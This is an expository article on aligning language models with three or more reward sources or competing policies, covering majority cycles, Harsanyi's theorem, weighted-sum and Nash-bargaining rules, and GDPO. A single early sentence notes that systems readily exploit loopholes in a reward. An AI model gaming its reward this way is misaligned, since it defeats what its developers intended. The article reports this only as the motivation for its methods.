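# Aligning AI Systems with More Than Two Competing Reward Sources or Policies

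## What a third source, response or policy changes

Preference alignment is the stage of training in which a language model learns from judgements of its own outputs. The developer starts with a model that can already follow instructions, has it write two or more responses to the same prompt, collects a judgement of which response is better, and trains it to write more responses of the preferred kind. A source is anything that supplies such a judgement, whether a person, a group of annotators, a learned scoring model, or a principal on whose behalf the system acts. Much of the theory developed around a single source or two competing models. Both cases are unusually simple, and results about them often fail when there are three sources or models.

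The method was first developed to address a problem in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes how hard it is for designers to specify a reward for a task such as helping in a household, and how readily a system exploits loopholes in a reward that looked adequate. People can often tell which of two answers is better without being able to define a good one, and in 2011 two research groups independently proposed inferring the goal from comparisons between behaviours.

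### From comparisons to a trained model

Given a prompt x, a language model assigns a probability π(y | x) to every possible response y. A model viewed this way is called a policy. The reference policy, π₀, is the fixed model from which training starts. Most of the theory holds one prompt fixed, so the formulas below omit x.

Because sources differ, the basic data are the proportions of sources that prefer one response to another. The population preference P(y ≻ y′) is the probability that a randomly drawn source prefers response y to response y′. If 70 of 100 annotators prefer y, then P(y ≻ y′) = 0.7.

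The standard pipeline, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), turns such proportions into scores. A reward model is a function r that gives each response one number. The usual link between the numbers and the comparisons is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(y ≻ y′) = exp(r(y)) / [exp(r(y)) + exp(r(y′))] = σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)).

Two responses with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring response about a 73 per cent chance, and a lead of 2 about 88 per cent. Developers fit r by maximum likelihood, which means finding the scores that make the recorded comparisons most probable. To do this, they minimise the sum of log(1 + exp(−(r(y⁺) − r(y⁻)))) over all recorded pairs, where y⁺ is the response the annotator preferred and y⁻ is the other one.

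In the next stage the reward model stands in for the annotators, and the policy learns to maximise

J(π) = E[r(y)] − τ · KL(π ‖ π₀), with y drawn from π.

The KL term is the sum over responses of π(y) log(π(y)/π₀(y)). It is zero when the new policy equals the reference policy and grows as the two diverge, and τ sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, the policy would put all its probability on the top-scoring response, even if that response scored highest only because of an error in the reward model. With the penalty, the best policy gives y a probability proportional to π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/τ).

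That exponential matters when sources disagree. Suppose the reference policy finds two responses equally likely and their scores differ by 0.1. The trained policy writes the higher-scoring one about 7 times as often at τ = 0.05, and about 148 times as often at τ = 0.02. A slight difference in how the reward model weighs its sources can therefore lead the policy to almost never write one of the responses. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) make this point in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey that applies social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions, to alignment. They also observe that the pipeline treats annotators as interchangeable and their conflicts as noise around a common truth. When annotators actually want different things, fitting one score resolves their disagreement by a rule that nobody chose.

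### Three set-ups

Work on alignment with many parties covers three mathematical problems, and papers do not always keep them apart.

Many sources may disagree about a single policy. Each source i has its own reward function rᵢ, but the developer must choose one policy π, which has no opponent. In *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens*, Cai, Zhao and colleagues (2026) write the general problem as maximising W(π) = F(U₁(π), …, Uₙ(π)), where Uᵢ(π) is the policy's value to source i and F combines these values. They class it as a problem outside game theory. The argument is over which F to use, because a sum, a minimum and a product lead to different policies. The problem becomes a game only if the sources choose strategically what to report.

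The second problem has many policies and one shared population preference, P, which already includes the sources' disagreements. The policies compete to write the response that a random source is more likely to prefer. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) sets up the version with two policies and trains directly on P, without a reward model. Policy π's score is P(π ≻ π′), the probability that its response is preferred to one from π′. The opponent is often an earlier copy of the same model rather than a rival product, and the developer wants only one policy at the end.

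In the remaining case each policy has a source of its own. Policy 1 tries to write responses that source 1 prefers to those of policy 2, while policy 2 does the same for source 2. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization*, study both kinds of competition. With a KL penalty, player i maximises

Jᵢ = E[Pᵢ(yᵢ ≻ the other players' responses)] − τ · KL(πᵢ ‖ π₀).

Known convergence results apply when every Pᵢ is the same, but the paper states that the formal guarantee no longer holds once the Pᵢ differ.

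The paper's introduction groups different set-ups together as reasons to go beyond two players: mixtures of annotators, differing criteria, several reward models and past checkpoints of the model. The first three are sources of preferences, but a checkpoint is a policy. It generates responses and doesn't judge them, so adding more checkpoints doesn't add a new source. In the experiments, the version that trains against past checkpoints takes all its preference signals from one reward model, ArmoRM, and only the other version uses three.

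### A running example

Three sources score four responses, a, b, c and d, to the same prompt. When comparing two responses, each source always prefers the one it scores higher.

| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.55 |
| Source 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.55 |
| Source 3 | 0.6 | 0 | 1 | 0.55 |
| Total | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.65 |

Source 1 prefers a to b (1 against 0.6), source 2 prefers b (1 against 0), and source 3 prefers a (0.6 against 0), so a beats b by two to one. By the same margin, b beats c, with sources 1 and 2 preferring b, and c beats a, with sources 2 and 3 preferring c. The next table gives the population preference, which is the share of sources that prefer the response in the row to the one in the column.

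| | over a | over b | over c | over d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | – | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| b | 1/3 | – | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| c | 2/3 | 1/3 | – | 2/3 |
| d | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | – |

Majorities prefer a to b, b to c, and c to a, which is a majority cycle. No response beats all the others, so the example has no Condorcet winner. Each source ranks the responses consistently, and the cycle appears only when we combine their rankings by majority vote. No reward model can reproduce the table, since it would need r(a) > r(b) > r(c) > r(a).

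Response d causes a separate problem because it loses two to one against each of a, b and c, yet has the highest total. Every source ranks d third, but only 0.05 behind its second choice, whereas a, b and c each get zero from one source. A comparison records that 0.6 is more than 0.55, but not by how much. If all three sources gave d less than about 0.533, it would lose on totals as well, and above 0.6 it would become every source's second choice and win every contest. Comparing totals also requires assuming that one point of reward is worth the same to each source, which the majority table does not require.

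Munos and colleagues give a similar example with three people and three responses, in which the same two-thirds majorities form a cycle. It is less clear how often this happens in real comparisons. *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (2026) reports a check on repeated samples of 64 responses to a prompt. In 73.8 per cent of the samples, the response with the best average win rate also beat each of the other 63. In the rest, it failed to beat at least one other response, so a cycle at the top was possible but not certain. These results come from a trained preference model, and a population with deep disagreements might produce more cycles or fewer.

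### Why two is special

With two sources, a strict majority means both of them. If both prefer a to b and b to c, then both prefer a to c, so the majority preference is always transitive and cannot form a cycle. *k-Majority Digraphs and the Hardness of Voting* (Bachmeier, Brandt and colleagues, 2017) traces this result to a theorem from 1941.

With three sources, majority votes between pairs of responses can produce any complete pattern of wins and losses among up to seven responses, depending on how the sources rank them. Some patterns among eight responses require more than three sources. David McGarvey proved in 1953 that every pattern is possible with enough sources.

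A cycle of majority preferences requires at least three sources. One consistent ranking can agree with at most two of the three steps "a over b", "b over c" and "c over a". Two sources can therefore supply at most four agreements, but a strict majority on every step requires six. Three sources can supply all six, so a cycle is possible. Four sources can supply only eight of the nine agreements they would need, because a strict majority of four is three. They can still form a cycle, but only over four or more responses.

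Two sources can produce a cycle in reward data if answers have Bradley–Terry noise and the sources have unequal weights. Equal weights prevent this, because the averaged preference for one option over another exceeds one half exactly when the first has the higher total reward, and total rewards cannot form a cycle. Suppose a large group gives a, b and c rewards of 0, 0.75 and 1.5, a group half its size gives them 8, 4 and 0, and members of both groups answer with Bradley–Terry noise. Then a beats b with probability 0.54, b beats c with probability 0.54, and c beats a with probability 0.55. The small group is already almost unanimous at a gap of 4, so a gap of 8 barely strengthens its preference, while the large group's milder preference keeps growing with the gap. The cycle is possible because a group whose members answer noisily behaves like many sources.

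Two sources can still conflict even without cycles, but a single weight describes the compromise between them. If we drop source 3 from the example and maximise w·r₁ + (1 − w)·r₂, the best response is b for every w below 5/7 and a for every w above it. Three sources have two free weights, so choosing a compromise means choosing a point in a triangle.

Combining preferences is even easier with two responses, however many sources there are, because a single majority vote either picks a winner or ties. Cycles require at least three responses. So does Arrow's theorem, which says that no rule for merging rankings into one collective ranking can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. The theorem applies even with two sources. In the example without source 3, a ties with both b and c, but both sources prefer b to c, so the majority results don't form a ranking.

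Two policies compared under one shared preference have a different advantage because they play a constant-sum game. Their win probabilities always add up to one, P(π ≻ π′) + P(π′ ≻ π) = 1, so John von Neumann's 1928 minimax theorem applies. Under this theorem, the highest win rate a player can guarantee itself equals the lowest rate its opponent can hold it to. Both policies play by the same rules, so that rate is one half, and some policy wins at least half the time against every rival.

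A third player ends this, even if the payoffs still add up to a constant. Daskalakis (2011) gives a short argument in *Topics in Algorithmic Game Theory*. Any two-player game, including one where both players can gain together, becomes a three-player zero-sum game if we add a bystander whose choices affect nobody and whose payoff is minus the sum of the other two. The original players still face the same game, with all its difficulties, so we learn almost nothing about a three-player game from knowing that its payoffs add up to a constant.

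Some three-player games keep part of the structure of two-player zero-sum games. *Zero-sum Polymatrix Games*, by Cai, Candogan and colleagues, studies games that split into separate two-player contests, where each player adds up its results and the grand total is always zero. Linear programming still finds a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing its own alone, but different equilibria can give the same player different payoffs. In the paper's example, players X, Y and Z each show heads or tails, and X can show only heads. X wins a point from Y if they match and otherwise loses one to Y. Y wins a point from Z if they match and otherwise loses one to Z. In one equilibrium, Y shows tails and Z shows heads, and X, Y and Z get −1, 0 and 1. In another, Y tosses a fair coin while Z shows heads, and all three get 0 on average. Z's safest strategy is to toss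 a fair coin, but no equilibrium includes it, whereas in a two-player constant-sum game the safest strategies are also the equilibrium strategies.

The effect of adding a third policy depends on how the policies are scored. If each policy earns its average win rate against the others, the game splits into pairwise contests. Cai and Zheng (2026) note in *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* that the two-policy solution is still an equilibrium in this case, so the extra opponents bring no theoretical gain. If a policy has to beat all the others at once, the game no longer splits into pairs, and the solution changes.

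| Three or more | What becomes possible | Why two are safe |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | Majority cycles, given three responses (four, if there are exactly four sources); more than one free weight | A strict majority of two is unanimous; one weight describes the trade-off |
| Responses | Majority cycles, given three sources; Arrow's theorem, given two | There is only one pair to compare |
| Policies | Loss of the minimax theorem, even in constant-sum games | One policy's gain is the other's loss |

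The last row assumes that the policies share one preference. If two policies are judged by separate sources, the minimax theorem no longer applies, even with only two players, because their win rates need not have a constant sum. Suppose source 1 of the example judges policy 1 and source 2 judges policy 2. If policy 1 outputs a and policy 2 outputs b, each source prefers the response of the policy it judges, and the two win rates add up to 2. If policy 1 outputs c and policy 2 outputs a, each source prefers the other policy's response, and the win rates add up to 0.

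## Weighted sums of rewards and Pareto-optimal policies

The simplest way to train one policy for several sources is to combine their rewards in a weighted sum. The developer gives each source i a nonnegative weight wᵢ, with the weights summing to one, and trains the policy to maximise Σᵢ wᵢE[rᵢ(y)]. A geometric argument and a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi both support this rule, but neither specifies the weights, which determine which response scores highest.

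### Pareto-optimal policies

A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy raises one source's expected reward without lowering another's. In the running example, always writing a is Pareto-optimal because a is the only response that source 1 scores at 1, so any other policy would lower source 1's expected reward. The same holds for b with source 2 and for c with source 3. Always writing d is also Pareto-optimal because it has the highest total reward. Any other policy has a lower total, so it must give at least one source a lower expected reward.

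Some responses fail this test only because policies can randomise. Suppose each source scored d at 0.5 instead of 0.55. No single response would be better than d for all three sources, since a, b and c each give one of them zero. But a policy that chooses a, b or c with equal probability gives every source 1.6/3 on average, or about 0.533, which is better than 0.5 for all three.

Randomisation is also why every Pareto-optimal policy maximises some weighted sum of the sources' expected rewards. Plot each policy as a point, with one coordinate for each source's expected reward. Tossing a biased coin to choose between two policies gives a point on the straight line between theirs, so the attainable points form a convex set, a shape without dents. A flat surface can touch any point on the edge of such a shape without cutting into it, and the tilt of the surface gives the weights. Critch and Russell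 (2017) use this argument to prove the result in *Servant of Many Masters*. They also assert the converse, that any policy maximising a weighted sum is Pareto-optimal, which holds if every weight is positive. If a source has weight zero, a policy can maximise the sum even when another policy would give that source more reward without reducing anyone else's.

Any rule that picks a Pareto-optimal policy therefore picks the same policy as a weighted sum for some choice of weights. This includes the Nash product, which multiplies the sources' gains. But those weights can be hard to find in advance. In the example, d has the highest weighted sum only if all three weights lie between about 0.30 and 0.37, and the weights that favour it fill about one three-hundredth of the triangle of possible weights.

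### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi's argument starts from preferences between lotteries, meaning prospects with known probabilities, such as the output of a policy that randomises. Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, set out three premises:

1. Each individual's preferences between lotteries satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory.
2. The preferences of the observer who judges for the group satisfy them too. In alignment the observer is the developer.
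3. The observer respects unanimity. If every individual is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the observer. If nobody prefers the second and somebody prefers the first, the observer prefers the first. This is the Pareto principle.

The observer therefore ranks lotteries by W = a₁U₁ + … + aₙUₙ + b, where Uᵢ is individual i's expected utility, b is a constant and the weights aᵢ are positive.

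*Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) gives a proof that needs almost no mathematics. Ann wants an apple and Bob wants a strawberry. In one coin toss, either both get their fruit or neither does, while in another, exactly one of them does. Each person has an even chance of getting their fruit in both tosses, so by the third premise the tosses are equally good. Under expected utility, W(both) + W(neither) = W(only Ann) + W(only Bob). If we set W(neither) to zero, the value of pleasing both is the sum of the values of pleasing each alone.

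This version assumes that Ann's outcome can vary while Bob's stays fixed. Harsanyi relied on the same assumption but did not state it until 1992. The assumption fails in alignment, where all the sources judge the same response, so no response can be *a* for source 1 and *c* for source 2. Later mathematicians used linear algebra to prove the theorem without it. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) gives a proof of this kind and points out a mistake in Harsanyi's original proof. In the general version, the weights may not be unique. For instance, if two sources have identical rewards, only their combined weight matters.

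Each premise has its critics. The usual objection to the first is that people violate the axioms, especially independence, under which adding the same chance of a third lottery to two others should not change which of them is better. A source that is itself a group may violate even transitivity. If we treated the three sources of the running example as one source that decides by majority, its preferences would form a cycle.

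Peter Diamond challenged the second premise in 1967 with a case where only one of two people can have a benefit. An observer who adds up expected utilities is indifferent between tossing a coin for it and giving it to the first person, although the coin gives the second person a fair chance. Similarly, if we leave d out of the running example and use equal weights, always writing a is exactly as good as writing a, b and c a third of the time each, even though always writing a gives source 2 nothing. Harsanyi replied that someone who judges for a group should meet ordinary standards of rationality, and Amartya Sen answered that those standards were the point in dispute.

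The third premise, the Pareto principle, is harder to defend when people disagree about facts. Mongin and Pivato give an example of what they call spurious unanimity. A project will either gain A 20 and lose B 10, or do the reverse. Each thinks the outcome that favours them has a probability of 0.6. Both therefore expect to gain 8 and support the project, but each thinks the other will probably lose. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) proves that a rule that only nearly satisfies the Pareto principle is still close to a weighted sum.

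Sen also objected to Harsanyi's conclusion because the utilities in the theorem represent how a person ranks gambles and need not measure how well off the person is. Hilary Greaves defends Harsanyi in *A Reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen–Weymark Debate on Utilitarianism* (2017), arguing that well-being has no precise scale of its own that utility could fail to match. For alignment, the difficulty arises earlier, because annotators compare single responses and hardly ever gambles. Squaring every score in the running example preserves each source's ranking but moves d from first place to last, with a total of about 0.91 against 1.36 for each of the others. We would need to know the sources' attitudes to gambles to decide which set of scores to add, and the usual training data don't contain them.

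### The best policy for n rewards

Write R(y) = w₁r₁(y) + … + wₙrₙ(y) for the combined reward. With the usual KL penalty for leaving the reference policy π₀, the objective is

J(π) = Σ π(y)R(y) − τ Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π₀(y)), summing over all responses y.

To find the best policy, define

π\*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(R(y)/τ) / Z,

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms gives R(y) = τ log(π\*(y)/π₀(y)) + τ log Z. If we put this into the objective, the π₀ terms cancel and leave

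J(π) = τ log Z − τ · KL(π ‖ π\*).

The first term is the same for every policy, and the KL term is smallest only when π equals π\*, so π\* is the unique best policy. It has the same form as for a single reward, with the weighted sum in place of r:

π\*(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp((1/τ) Σ wᵢrᵢ(y)).

Because the weights add up to one, π\* is also a weighted geometric mean of the policies that would be best for each source alone. In symbols, π\*(y) ∝ π₁(y)^w₁ · … · πₙ(y)^wₙ, where πᵢ(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(rᵢ(y)/τ).

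The next table applies the formula to the running example, with τ = 0.05 and a reference policy that gives all four responses equal probability. Each cell gives the combined reward, followed by the probability of the response.

| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.533 (23%) | 0.533 (23%) | 0.533 (23%) | 0.55 (32%) |
| Weights 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.58 (47%) | 0.54 (21%) | 0.48 (6%) | 0.55 (26%) |
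| Equal weights, source 1's scores doubled | 0.867 (88%) | 0.733 (6%) | 0.533 (0.1%) | 0.733 (6%) |

With equal weights, d scores highest by a small margin. Shifting less than 0.07 of the weight to source 1 puts a first instead. Doubling source 1's scores also puts a first, by a much larger margin, even though source 1's preferences have not changed.

### Rewards without a common unit

If a reward function r represents a source's preferences between random policies, then so does αr + β for any positive α and any β. Adding β multiplies exp(R(y)/τ) by the same factor for every response, so Z cancels it. But multiplying a source's rewards by α has the same effect as multiplying its weight by α, so "equal weights" has no definite meaning until someone fixes the units. A developer who adds the raw scores of three reward models has chosen weights without knowing what they are. Bradley–Terry scores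 have a unit, because a given difference in scores always means the same chance of being preferred, but it is doubtful that this unit measures how much a source cares.

One remedy is to rescale each source's rewards so that its worst response gets 0 and its best gets 1. Economists call the resulting rule relative utilitarianism, and Mongin and Pivato list several derivations of it from axioms. The rule assumes that the gap between best and worst matters equally to every source, and its result depends on which responses are on the list. All three sources in the running example already use the full range from 0 to 1. Adding a terrible response e, which source 1 scores at −1 and the others at 0, doubles source 1's range, so rescaling turns its scores for a, b, c and d into 1, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.775. The totals become 1.6, 1.8, 2.1 and 1.875. The winner changes from d to c, which source 1 scored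 lowest of the original four, even though no sensible policy would ever write e.

Dividing by the standard deviation of a source's scores over a sample of responses is less sensitive to a single extreme score, but it assumes instead that the typical spread of scores matters equally to every source. A source whose scores barely differ between responses then has as much influence as one that rates half of them intolerable. The spread also depends on which policy generated the sample, so the relative weight of the sources' raw scores changes as training changes the policy.

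### Covering many weights

A developer who doesn't know the right weights can prepare policies for many of them and choose later. The direct method, multi-objective RLHF, trains a separate policy for each weight vector. If each of n weights is a multiple of 1/m, there are (m + n − 1)! / (m! (n − 1)!) possible vectors. Steps of 0.1 give 11 vectors for two sources, 66 for three, 1,001 for five and 92,378 for ten. Even a fine grid can miss some options. In the running example without the KL penalty, d wins at none of the 66 vectors in steps of 0.1 and none of the 231 in steps of 0.05.

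Interpolation needs only one training run per source. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) explains that Rewarded Soups trains one expert model on each reward, then averages the experts' parameters in proportion to the reward weights. A variant, Bone Soups, trains its experts on skewed mixtures of the rewards so that the merged model can reach trade-offs beyond those of the experts. Multi-objective decoding keeps all the experts in memory and combines their predictions while generating text, which requires them to share a vocabulary.

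Averaging parameters takes little compute, but the averaged model may not be the best policy for the averaged reward. The formula for π\* uses a geometric mean of the experts' probabilities, and an ordinary average can be badly wrong. In the running example at τ = 0.05, each source's own expert writes its favourite response almost every time and d about once in 8,000 times. An ordinary average of the three experts would write d just as rarely, while the correct policy for equal weights writes it 32 per cent of the time. Developers have to test how close a merged language model comes to the geometric mean.

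A third approach trains one model that takes the weights as an input. *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion* (2026) describes one such method, MO-ODPO, which draws random weights during training and writes them at the start of the prompt, for example "Helpfulness: 0.5, Harmlessness: 0.5". Cai and colleagues group MO-ODPO with CLP and Panacea. In Rewards-in-Context, the prompt contains a target score for each reward instead of a weight, so the developer must know each reward's range and again faces the problem of units. A conditioned model also learns only from the weights drawn in training. If the developer drew them uniformly in the running example, about one draw in 300 would favour d.

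Published comparisons don't always test whether a model follows its weights. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) compares several methods on three reward models, for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. For the methods that accept a weight vector, it reports the highest rewards across all the vectors tried. This measures how far a method can push the rewards, but gives little information about whether it produces the particular balance a user asks for.

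### Normalising each reward separately

Much recent training uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the model writes a group of responses to each prompt and the responses are compared. A response's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation, and training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely. Developers with several rewards usually add them up first and normalise the total. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows that this loses information. For example, suppose there are two responses and a reward for passing each of two tests. If the first response fails both tests, the advantages are −0.71 and 0.71 whether the second passes one test or both.

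Their alternative, GDPO, normalises each reward within the group, multiplies the results by the weights and then adds them. Passing one test now gives an advantage of 0.71, and passing both gives 1.41. GDPO then rescales the advantages over the whole training batch so that they don't grow with the number of rewards. *Decomposer* (2026), which trains a model to turn sheet music into programs, uses GDPO for a related reason. When developers add rewards before normalising, a high-variance reward can dominate the total even if the others have substantial weights.

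Liu and colleagues tested GDPO with three rewards on 24,000 programming problems, using the model DeepSeek-R1-7B. The first reward was the share of test cases the program passed, the second was for correct answers within a length limit, and the third was for code that ran without errors. The table gives the results on four benchmarks as percentages, with GRPO first and GDPO second.

| | Test cases passed | Over the length limit | Programs with errors |
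|---|---|---|---|
| Apps | 68.1 → 67.8 | 11.2 → 8.5 | 20.3 → 18.8 |
| CodeContests | 65.6 → 65.6 | 19.3 → 15.8 | 3.9 → 2.5 |
| Codeforces | 69.5 → 69.4 | 16.9 → 13.6 | 2.5 → 1.8 |
| Taco | 44.4 → 45.1 | 14.7 → 10.6 | 30.0 → 28.0 |

GDPO did better on length and errors everywhere and about equally well on test cases. On CodeContests, adding a third reward, for error-free code, to the two-reward version of GDPO cut the share of programs with errors from 13.2 to 2.5 per cent. The share over the length limit rose from 14.3 to 15.8 per cent, and the pass rate barely changed. These rewards are automatic checks that a good program can satisfy at once, so the experiment is an easier case than three groups of people who want different answers.

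Changing the weights gave little control over the model's behaviour in a mathematics task with one reward for correct answers and one for short answers. Liu and colleagues lowered the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 and then to 0.5, but the share of overlong answers on problems from AIME, a difficult American competition, moved by at most 1.3 percentage points. It clearly rose only at 0.25. Length was so much easier to learn that the model satisfied it first at almost any weight. Giving the length reward only for correct answers worked better. Under GDPO, this raised accuracy on AIME from 53.1 to 57.7 per cent, while overlong answers rose from 0.2 to 12.3 per cent. Because the length reward then depends on correctness, the combined reward is no longer a weighted sum of the original two.

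GDPO departs from a fixed weighted sum because it divides reward i by its standard deviation σᵢ, which varies from prompt to prompt. The effective weight is therefore wᵢ/σᵢ rather than wᵢ. If 15 of 16 responses meet the length limit, the one that fails gets an advantage of −3.75 on that reward, whereas if half of them fail, each failure gets only −0.97. Across many prompts, the effective weights can differ so much that every source would gain from a trade in which it accepts slightly less reward on prompts where it has little at stake and gets more on prompts where it has a lot at stake. Normalising each reward separately makes training more stable, but the resulting policy need not be Pareto-optimal.

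### Sources with different beliefs

So far every source has agreed on the probabilities. Critch and Russell study AI systems whose principals have different beliefs about the world. In their example, a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob, who each value half a cake at 20 and a whole one at 30. Alice is 90 per cent sure that the cake is red and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it is green, though neither cares about the colour. If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives all of a red cake to Alice and all of a green one to Bob, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both prefer the second policy, but a robot that maximises a sum with fixed weights can't follow it. With nearly equal weights it always splits the cake, and with very unequal weights it gives the whole cake to the same person whatever the colour.

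The Pareto-optimal policies have weights that move. At each step the system maximises

Σ wᵢ · Pᵢ(observations so far) · Eᵢ[Uᵢ],

where Pᵢ is the probability that principal i's beliefs gave to what the system has observed, given its own actions, and Eᵢ is the expectation under the same beliefs. Principals whose predictions come true gain weight, by the same arithmetic that Bayes' rule applies to competing hypotheses. If all the principals share the same beliefs, the extra factors are equal and Harsanyi's fixed weights return.

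Critch and Russell work through the case of two principals and note that the result extends to more. Suppose the three sources of the running example start with equal weights and give probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 to an event that then happens. Their weights become 0.60, 0.33 and 0.07. After a second, independent event with the same probabilities, the weights become 0.76, 0.23 and 0.01. The best response is d at the start, b after the first event and a after the second. By then, source 3 has lost nearly all its influence, even on questions unrelated to its mistaken predictions.

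Whether this is a good outcome depends on whether agreement between people who hold different beliefs deserves respect. The cake bet is a case of spurious unanimity. Whatever the colour, one person gets 30 and the other gets nothing, so the total is 30 instead of 40. Mongin and Pivato present a theorem that makes the conflict precise. Suppose two individuals and the observer all maximise expected utility, each with their own probabilities, and the observer respects unanimity. If the individuals' utilities differ and they agree on the ranking of at least one pair of prospects, their beliefs must be identical. With more than two individuals, there are some further exceptions. Critch and Russell keep unanimity by letting their system value the same slice of cake differently depending on its colour. Disagreement about how heavily to discount the future causes a similar problem. *Consistent Aggregation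 of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) argues that a consistent combined reward must then depend on past events as well as the current state.

In 2004, Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler proposed respecting unanimity only where people agree on the relevant probabilities. The observer then maximises a fixed weighted sum of utilities, using a weighted average of everyone's beliefs, and with equal weights the robot always splits the cake. But averaging can discard what people know. Mongin and Pivato describe two people who initially give three possibilities the probabilities 0.49, 0.02 and 0.49. One then learns that the third is false, and the other that the first is false. Together they know that the second is true, yet each gives it a probability of only 0.04, so the average is also 0.04. Critch and Russell set such cases aside by assuming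 that the principals have already compared their beliefs and still disagree. That assumption suits companies or states negotiating over a shared system, which may not join unless each expects to gain. It suits annotators much less, since they never meet and never agreed to let their influence depend on the accuracy of their predictions.

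## Maximin, Nash bargaining and proportional shares

With a weighted sum, the developer must decide how much one source should give up for another's gain. Three other kinds of rule base this trade-off on what each source ends up with. Maximin raises the reward of the worst-off source as far as possible. Nash bargaining maximises the product of the sources' gains over what they would get without an agreement. Proportional rules give each group influence in proportion to its size.

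### Three rules and what they compare

Uᵢ(π) is source i's expected reward under policy π. The maximin policy is the one that maximizes minᵢ Uᵢ(π). In the running example, that policy always writes d, which has the highest total reward and gives each source 0.55. Without d, the maximin policy writes a, b or c with equal probability, which gives each source an expected reward of 0.533.

Maximin ranks policies only by the reward of the worst-off source. Suppose a fourth source scores every response at 0.2. No policy can raise the minimum above 0.2, so all policies that give the other three sources at least 0.2 tie under maximin. Leximin breaks such ties by maximising the second-lowest reward, then the third-lowest, and so on. Here it chooses d again.

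Nash bargaining needs a disagreement point, which lists the reward δᵢ that each source would get if the sources failed to agree. Among the policies that give every source at least δᵢ, it picks the one that maximises

(U₁(π) − δ₁) · (U₂(π) − δ₂) · … · (Uₙ(π) − δₙ).

With every δᵢ at zero, d scores 0.55³, or about 0.166, against 0.152 for the equal lottery. No policy beats d, because numbers with a limited total have the largest product when they are equal. John Nash showed in 1950 that maximizing this product is the only rule that meets four conditions. The result must be Pareto-optimal, treat parties in identical positions the same, and stay the same when a party changes its unit or when we delete options that the rule did not choose. *Fairness-Aware Performance Evaluation for Multi-Party Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) gives the usual assumptions for a unique solution. The set of attainable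 rewards must be closed and convex, as it is here.

The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, a relative of the Nash rule, gives each party the same fraction of the most it could gain. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) compares the two rules using a pie divided between two people. The first values a share x at x, and the second values the remainder at √(1 − x). The Nash rule gives the first person 67 per cent of the pie, while maximin and Kalai–Smorodinsky both give 62 per cent. The split with the largest total value would give the first person 75 per cent.

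Under random dictatorship, the simplest proportional rule, the policy outputs each group's favourite response with a probability equal to the group's share of the population. In the running example, it outputs a, b and c a third of the time each. Every source gets 0.533, slightly less than it would get from d, so exact proportionality can leave everyone worse off.

The rules differ in how far they depend on the sources' reward scales.

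| | Result if we double one source's rewards | Result if we add a constant to one source's rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Can change | Stays the same |
| Maximin and leximin | Can change | Can change |
| Nash product | Stays the same, if δᵢ doubles too | Stays the same, if δᵢ moves too |
| Random dictatorship | Stays the same | Stays the same |

Maximin requires the strongest assumption, that we can tell which of two sources is worse off. The Nash product avoids that comparison but depends on the disagreement point. Random dictatorship weights each response by how many people rank it first and ignores the rest of their preferences, including how much they would dislike another group's choice.

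### Disagreement points and extreme sources

Maximin and the Nash product agree on d, but this agreement is easily broken. The next table shows the policies that result from three changes to the example, without a KL penalty. Where sources have fallbacks, maximin maximises the smallest gain that any source makes over its fallback.

| | Maximin | Nash product |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | d 100% | d 100% |
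| Source 1's scores doubled | b 17%, c 43%, d 40% | d 100% |
| Source 1 has a fallback of 0.5 | a 64%, b 36% | a 59%, b 32%, d 9% |
| 33 copies of each source, plus one extreme source | a 77%, b 23% | a 11%, b 1%, d 88% |

Doubling source 1's scores helped it under a weighted sum but hurts it under maximin. The doubled scores make source 1 appear well off, so maximin shifts towards the other sources, and source 1's reward falls from 0.55 to 0.32 on its original scale. In the third case, source 1 gets 0.5 if there is no agreement, so d gives it almost no gain. Both rules move towards a, and under the Nash product the three sources get 0.83, 0.37 and 0.40.

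The extreme source in the last case scores *a* at 0.3 and everything else at zero. It is only one source in a hundred, but maximin drops *d* entirely to raise that source's reward to 0.23, which lowers the reward of each of the 33 copies of source 2 from 0.55 to 0.23. Maximising the Nash product also keeps every source above zero, but the resulting policy writes *a* only 11 per cent of the time, because the product also includes the rewards of the other 99 sources. A policy that maximises an equally weighted sum would still write *d* every time.

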